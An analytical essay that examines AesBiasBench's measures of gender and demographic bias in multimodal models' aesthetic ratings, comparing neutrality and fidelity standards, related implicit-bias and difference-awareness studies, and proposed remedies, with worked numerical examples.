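A model's answer may change with the viewer's stated gender, and whether that is a fault depends on how the model should have answered. Li and colleagues use two standards: neutrality, under which answers should stay the same when the prompt states an identity, and fidelity, under which they should change in line with how the named group's real preferences differ. IFD and NRD measure departures from neutrality, and AAS measures fidelity.

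If the groups really differ, no model can meet both standards. Suppose women and men label 100 photographs, and their labels differ on 30 of them:

| | positive | normal | negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labels | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Men's labels | 40 | 50 | 10 |

A model that matches every label when given the corresponding group's cue has perfect fidelity, but its IFD is 0.067, which Li and colleagues would count as stereotype bias. A model that answers "normal" for every photograph has an IFD of zero, although it matches only 40 of the women's labels and 50 of the men's. A model that ignores gender can match at most one group on each of the 30 disputed photographs, so it can match at most 170 of the 200 labels, or 85%.

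The standards conflict only on those 30 photographs. On the other 70, women and men agree on the answer, so a model that answers differently "as a woman" and "as a man" breaks neutrality and gets at least one answer wrong. Researchers could count these differences without deciding which standard is right, as long as they use photographs on which enough women and men clearly agree.

Some of the benchmark's results fail both standards. When given the female cue, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer about emotion on at least 38% of photographs, and its agreement with women fell. We can call that a fault without knowing how much women and men really differ.

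Li and colleagues describe neutrality as demographic parity, a term more familiar from research on decisions about who gets a job or a loan. When a model calls a landscape "positive" while answering as a woman, no woman gains or loses anything. Any unfairness in an unequal share of "positive" answers therefore has to come from how someone uses them.

### Three uses

Li and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that some applications, such as recommendation systems, need a model to behave differently for different groups, and conclude that the right balance depends on the use. This is reasonable, but for some uses neither standard is enough.

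A photo contest judge should give a picture the same score whether or not someone mentions a viewer's gender. This kind of neutrality doesn't determine which picture wins. Suppose women give two finalists average scores of 3.8 and 3.5, and men give them 3.4 and 3.6. If both genders count equally, the first picture wins by 3.60 to 3.55. If men supply two-thirds of the ratings, the second wins by 3.57 to 3.53. A model trained to reproduce either average could be neutral, so the organizers still have to decide how much weight to give each gender's ratings.

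They also have to decide whether they want an average. Taylor and colleagues point out that in AVA, the photo-contest dataset, the pictures that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. A judge trained on average scores can't distinguish a picture that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the voters love and half dislike.

Fidelity suits a recommendation system better, although a group's preference is a crude guide to one person's. If 60% of women and 40% of men like flower pictures, a system that shows them only to women is wrong about 40% of its users, compared with 50% if it treated everyone alike. But men who like flower pictures would stop seeing them, so the system would collect few ratings that could correct its mistake. Goree and colleagues raise a related worry that assumptions made while collecting aesthetic datasets could become self-fulfilling.

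A filter for training images usually gets no information about a viewer. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor receives only a picture, so it can't respond to a viewer's identity and is neutral in this sense. It still rejected nearly all the abstract art in Taylor and colleagues' audit. A filter that matched women's and men's tastes equally well would still reject abstract art if most people of both genders preferred realistic pictures.

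Taylor and colleagues recommend measuring specific properties, such as photorealism, rather than seeking a better universal score, so that developers can say openly what they are selecting for. They also warn that including more pictures of a group can hurt its members, because people have used image generators to make sexual images of women without their consent. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing which pictures it keeps and what a generator trained on them can do, and the two-prompt test measures neither.

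### From a changed answer to "latent social biases"

Identity descriptions influence the models' answers, and Li and colleagues conclude that this reveals "latent social biases". That conclusion depends on at least four claims, and the benchmark tests some of them much better than others.

- **The identity cue caused the change.** The design supports this fairly well, because the picture and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs of identical prompts, so some of the changes could be noise. Noise can't easily explain the largest ones.
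- **The change depends on which group the prompt names.** IFD and NRD compare the groups' cues with each other, so they do test this, although noise inflates NRD. But the benchmark has no irrelevant cues, such as the zodiac signs and house numbers that researchers have tried with text. Without them, nobody can tell whether "woman" and "man" change the answers more than "Cancer" and "Gemini" would.
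- **The change departs from what the group prefers.** Li and colleagues test this directly only for gender on the emotion task, where agreement with women's labels fell in 13 of 15 models. For the other tasks and traits on PARA, they report which group was closest, which doesn't show whether stating an identity helped or hurt.
- **The change does harm.** The benchmark assumes this. Nobody in the study used the models' answers to choose a picture or make a recommendation. A woman whose photo app became less accurate after she stated her gender would have a clear complaint, but the study includes no such user.

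Calling the bias "latent" also implies that the models already had it and the prompt only exposed it. Because the prompt included an instruction to use the additional information, researchers would need to find the same shift when the user's gender is mentioned only in passing to support that claim.

For most of the 19 models, then, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that they agree with PARA's women less when told to judge emotion as a woman than they do by default. Even this is uncertain for models whose agreement changed by only one or two percentage points.

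### From a default skew to favoritism

The default results are not enough to show that the models favor the taste of young, educated women. Li and colleagues measure which group's labels each model matches best, but they don't rule out the effects of group size or of how each group uses the rating scale.

Even a real gap isn't necessarily favoritism. In the example with 30 disputed photographs, a model that gives one answer per picture can't match both groups' labels. If every answer matches one group or the other, the model treats them equally only when it matches each on exactly 15 photographs. Any other split produces a default skew, so the size of a skew matters more than whether one exists.

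Equal treatment can also reduce overall accuracy. Suppose two-thirds of an app's users are women. A model that always gives the answer women prefer matches 100% of women's labels and 70% of men's, which averages 90% across users. A model that splits the disagreements evenly matches 85% of each group's labels. The developer might reasonably choose either model, but only the first would look like favoritism in the benchmark.

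It also isn't obvious who benefits from a model's default judgments. A viewer benefits if an app picks pictures she likes. In a contest, a default that matches women's taste benefits photographers whose work appeals to women, and many of those photographers may be men. The benchmark records neither the photographers' gender nor any outcome for viewers.

Comparing groups could also miss much of the unfairness. In Goree and colleagues' study, the average scores fit some people much better than others, but these differences did not follow demographic lines. Goree and colleagues connect this finding to a criticism from feminist philosophy that supposedly universal standards of beauty tend to reflect the values of people who already have cultural authority. Their results support the claim that one standard will serve some people better than others, but don't show that the people it serves best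 belong to a dominant demographic group.

### What "implicit" means

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people can express and control, from implicit bias, which is automatic and unintentional. The best-known measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Someone who responds faster when "woman" shares a key with "home" than when it shares one with "career" is said to associate women with home, even if they reject that view when asked.

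Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025, adapted this idea to eight language models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on existing tests. For example, on questions without enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave models two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked them to write one of the names after each word in a list. They scored the answers as

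bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1.

If a model assigns Julia five wedding words and two office words, and Ben the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect stereotype. On average, the models showed stereotypical associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. These scores were higher in larger models, unlike IFD in the InternVL2.5 series.

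Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by asking models which of two people should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give the wedding workshop to Julia, but it was less biased when it judged one person at a time. In a combined test, each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. This gives some reason to care about the word associations, although Bai and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether implicit bias predicts behavior in people or models.

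Li and colleagues present their work as an extension of this research, and describe implicit bias in it as "systematic and unconscious associations". But Bai and colleagues say that an indirect test doesn't show whether anything is conscious or unconscious. They use "implicit" to describe how researchers measure an association. They also don't necessarily want a model with no such associations, since it might be unable to recognize a stereotype.

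Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VISBIAS*, test multimodal models for explicit and implicit bias. For explicit bias, they show a model photographs of people and ask about each person's income, education, politics or religion. For implicit bias, they ask the model to describe a photograph or complete a partly filled personal form. They define the two kinds by level of awareness, as psychologists do, but the tests actually differ in whether the model is openly asked to judge someone.

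The models Huang and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, generally did well on the direct questions but still produced stereotypes in the descriptions and forms. For example, "doctor" was more typical of descriptions of men and "nurse" of descriptions of women. The scoring may account for part of this contrast, because it counts a refusal as unbiased. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all refused the direct multiple-choice questions in plain text. A model that refuses to guess someone's salary may have the same associations as one that answers.

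These tests differ from AesBiasBench in where the group appears:

| Test | Where the group appears | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, associations | names or group words in the prompt | match words to them |
| Huang and colleagues, explicit | the person in the picture | judge that person |
| Huang and colleagues, implicit | the person in the picture, or entries on a form | describe the picture or complete the form |
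| AesBiasBench, identity prompt | the viewer named in the prompt | judge the picture |
| AesBiasBench, default prompt | nowhere, unless the picture shows people | judge the picture |

AesBiasBench's identity prompts are a fairly direct test because they name a group and have the model judge on that group's behalf. A closer equivalent of Bai and colleagues' method would be to show a model a photograph of flowers and one of a car, and ask which Julia should hang in her office and which Ben should hang in his. If the model kept giving Julia the flowers and Ben the car, this would reveal an association that it might not express when asked what women like.

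A default skew differs from implicit bias, which links a group to some attribute, whether in people or in models. A model could have a default skew without representing any group at all. For example, a program that answers "normal" to every picture will most closely match whichever group uses "normal" most. The skew also falls outside Li and colleagues' definition of aesthetic bias, which requires judgments to vary with identity while the picture stays the same. "Unrepresentative taste" would be a more accurate name, though the skew can still matter to the people whose taste the model doesn't match.

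### The case for treating groups differently

Neutrality is a common standard in research on language models. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They argue that ignoring these differences is often the wrong goal. For example, a US employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

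They also distinguish between questions about facts, questions that depend on values, and questions that don't specify which of the two is wanted. "As a woman, please analyze the provided image" is of the third kind, because the model could try to predict what most women would say or decide that gender shouldn't matter. IFD has the same problem, because it measures a difference without establishing what the difference should have been. Comparing the answers with women's real ratings makes the question factual.

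Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 on eight sets of questions. In each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups half of the time and treats them alike the other half. They used two scores:

- *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- *Contextual awareness* takes those correct distinctions and divides them by their own number plus the number of distinctions the model made where it should have made none.

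GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness, even on factual questions. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed their answer when told to avoid bias.

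The same scores would work for photographs. Suppose women and men disagree on 30 photographs and agree on 70. A model correctly distinguishes their tastes on 12 of the 30, but also gives different answers for women and men on 20 of the 70. Its difference awareness is 12/30 = 0.40 and its contextual awareness is 12/(12 + 20) = 0.38. The second score depends partly on how rare real differences are, so a fair test would use equal numbers of photographs with and without disagreement, as Wang, Phan and colleagues do with their questions.

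*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that the low scores may have another explanation, which is that models can recognize the differences but default to equal treatment because they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Splitting the task into two steps improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. An aesthetic version could first ask whether women and men would judge a picture differently, and then ask for the rating. This would help only if the model has learned something about the difference, and Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found little sign of this in the one model they audited.

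### Flattening and caricature

Asking a model to answer for a group can misrepresent that group, even when it really does differ from others. In the study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, the models often sounded like outsiders. They also flattened groups. Across 100 answers per group to each question, all four models gave less varied answers than the group's real members did on nearly every measure. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve the problem, because its text became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's on most measures.

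They attribute this partly to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text. AesBiasBench adds to the flattening by giving each group only one label per picture. A model that matches the label gets a full score even when almost half of the group disagrees with that label.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also object that identity prompts essentialize people by treating gender or race as a fixed trait that explains what someone thinks. They found that demographic labels weren't needed to get the widest range of answers from any model in their study. Invented personal profiles usually worked best. But they consider identity prompts less harmful for subjective labeling tasks, which are similar to rating pictures, and allow that the prompts may sometimes be acceptable there.

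Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature more precisely, as a simulated answer that is distinguishable from the model's default answer and exaggerates the traits that set the group apart. When they asked GPT-4 about computers and electronics, for example, its answers as a nonbinary person focused on LGBTQ+ activism instead of the topic. IFD can't detect caricature, because a changed answer alone is not a caricature.

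Cheng and colleagues measure exaggeration in free text, but a simpler measure is possible with ratings: the gap between a model's answers for two groups divided by the gap between the groups' real ratings. If women rate portraits 0.1 points higher than men and the model's answers differ by 0.5 points in the same direction, the ratio is 5 and the model is exaggerating the difference. A ratio of 0 means neutrality on average, 1 means fidelity on average, and a negative ratio means that the model reverses the difference. In the text study by Occhipinti and colleagues, models exaggerated the average gap between Black and White raters of offensive comments by about half. Qwen2-VL's age gaps on EVA's photographs were tiny and in the wrong direction. The ratio is unreliable when the real gap is close to zero, as it may be for gender on many pictures.

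Cheng and colleagues also warn that a default isn't neutral, partly because English speakers often use "person" to mean a man. Even the cue "as a viewer" might therefore suggest a particular kind of viewer.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that distinguishing between groups in the wrong situation is unfair and makes differences look fixed. Their best examples concern laws and statistics, where anyone can look up the difference. Differences in aesthetic judgment have to be measured first, and the recorded traits of PARA's raters explain very little of how their ratings depart from the average. The case for adjusting a model's ratings to a stated gender is therefore weak, at least until someone finds pictures on which women and men reliably disagree.

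### Which remedy serves which standard

Li and colleagues suggest three remedies, one of which is to edit a model's internal representations to weaken the links between demographic traits and aesthetic preferences. This serves neutrality, but it would remove accurate links as well as false ones. In the example with 100 photographs, a perfectly faithful model edited this way would drop from matching every label to matching at most 85% of them on average.

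Another option is to rebalance the training data. Adding examples of fear from men, for instance, would make a model more neutral, but it would reduce fidelity if women in PARA really do choose fear more often. Rebalancing by collecting ratings from people who are missing from the data is easier to justify under either standard, because it could both reduce a default skew and help a model learn real differences.

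They also suggest further training with a penalty based on their scores. The result would depend on which score a developer chose. A penalty on IFD alone pushes a model toward giving everyone the same mix of answers, so a model could avoid it entirely by answering "normal" to everything. A penalty on gaps in agreement could lower a model's agreement with one group without raising it for another. For example, a model that matches 70% of women's labels and 50% of men's could close the gap by dropping to 50% for women. A developer would need to combine this penalty with a reward for agreeing with each group.

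Instructing a model to ignore gender is easier than any of these, and suits a model that judges contests. In a recommendation system, the instruction could suppress the few real differences, as the debiasing instructions did in tests by Wang, Phan and colleagues.

A system that learns from a person's own ratings is meant to match that person's taste, and it doesn't need their gender to do so. In Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's data, past ratings predicted new ones clearly better than demographic profiles did. However, much of that advantage may come from learning how generously a person rates, which doesn't help an app rank pictures for them.

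Fitting a model to each person's own ratings doesn't help everyone equally. Goree and colleagues fitted an older model to 20 choices from each participant. Its average accuracy didn't change significantly, but the standard deviation of accuracy across people rose from 0.065 to 0.129, so some people got much better predictions and others much worse. Newer systems have done better on average, especially with art. A developer should still check how many users lose accuracy, because an improved average can hide them. A contest judge or a training filter also has no single viewer whose ratings it could learn from.
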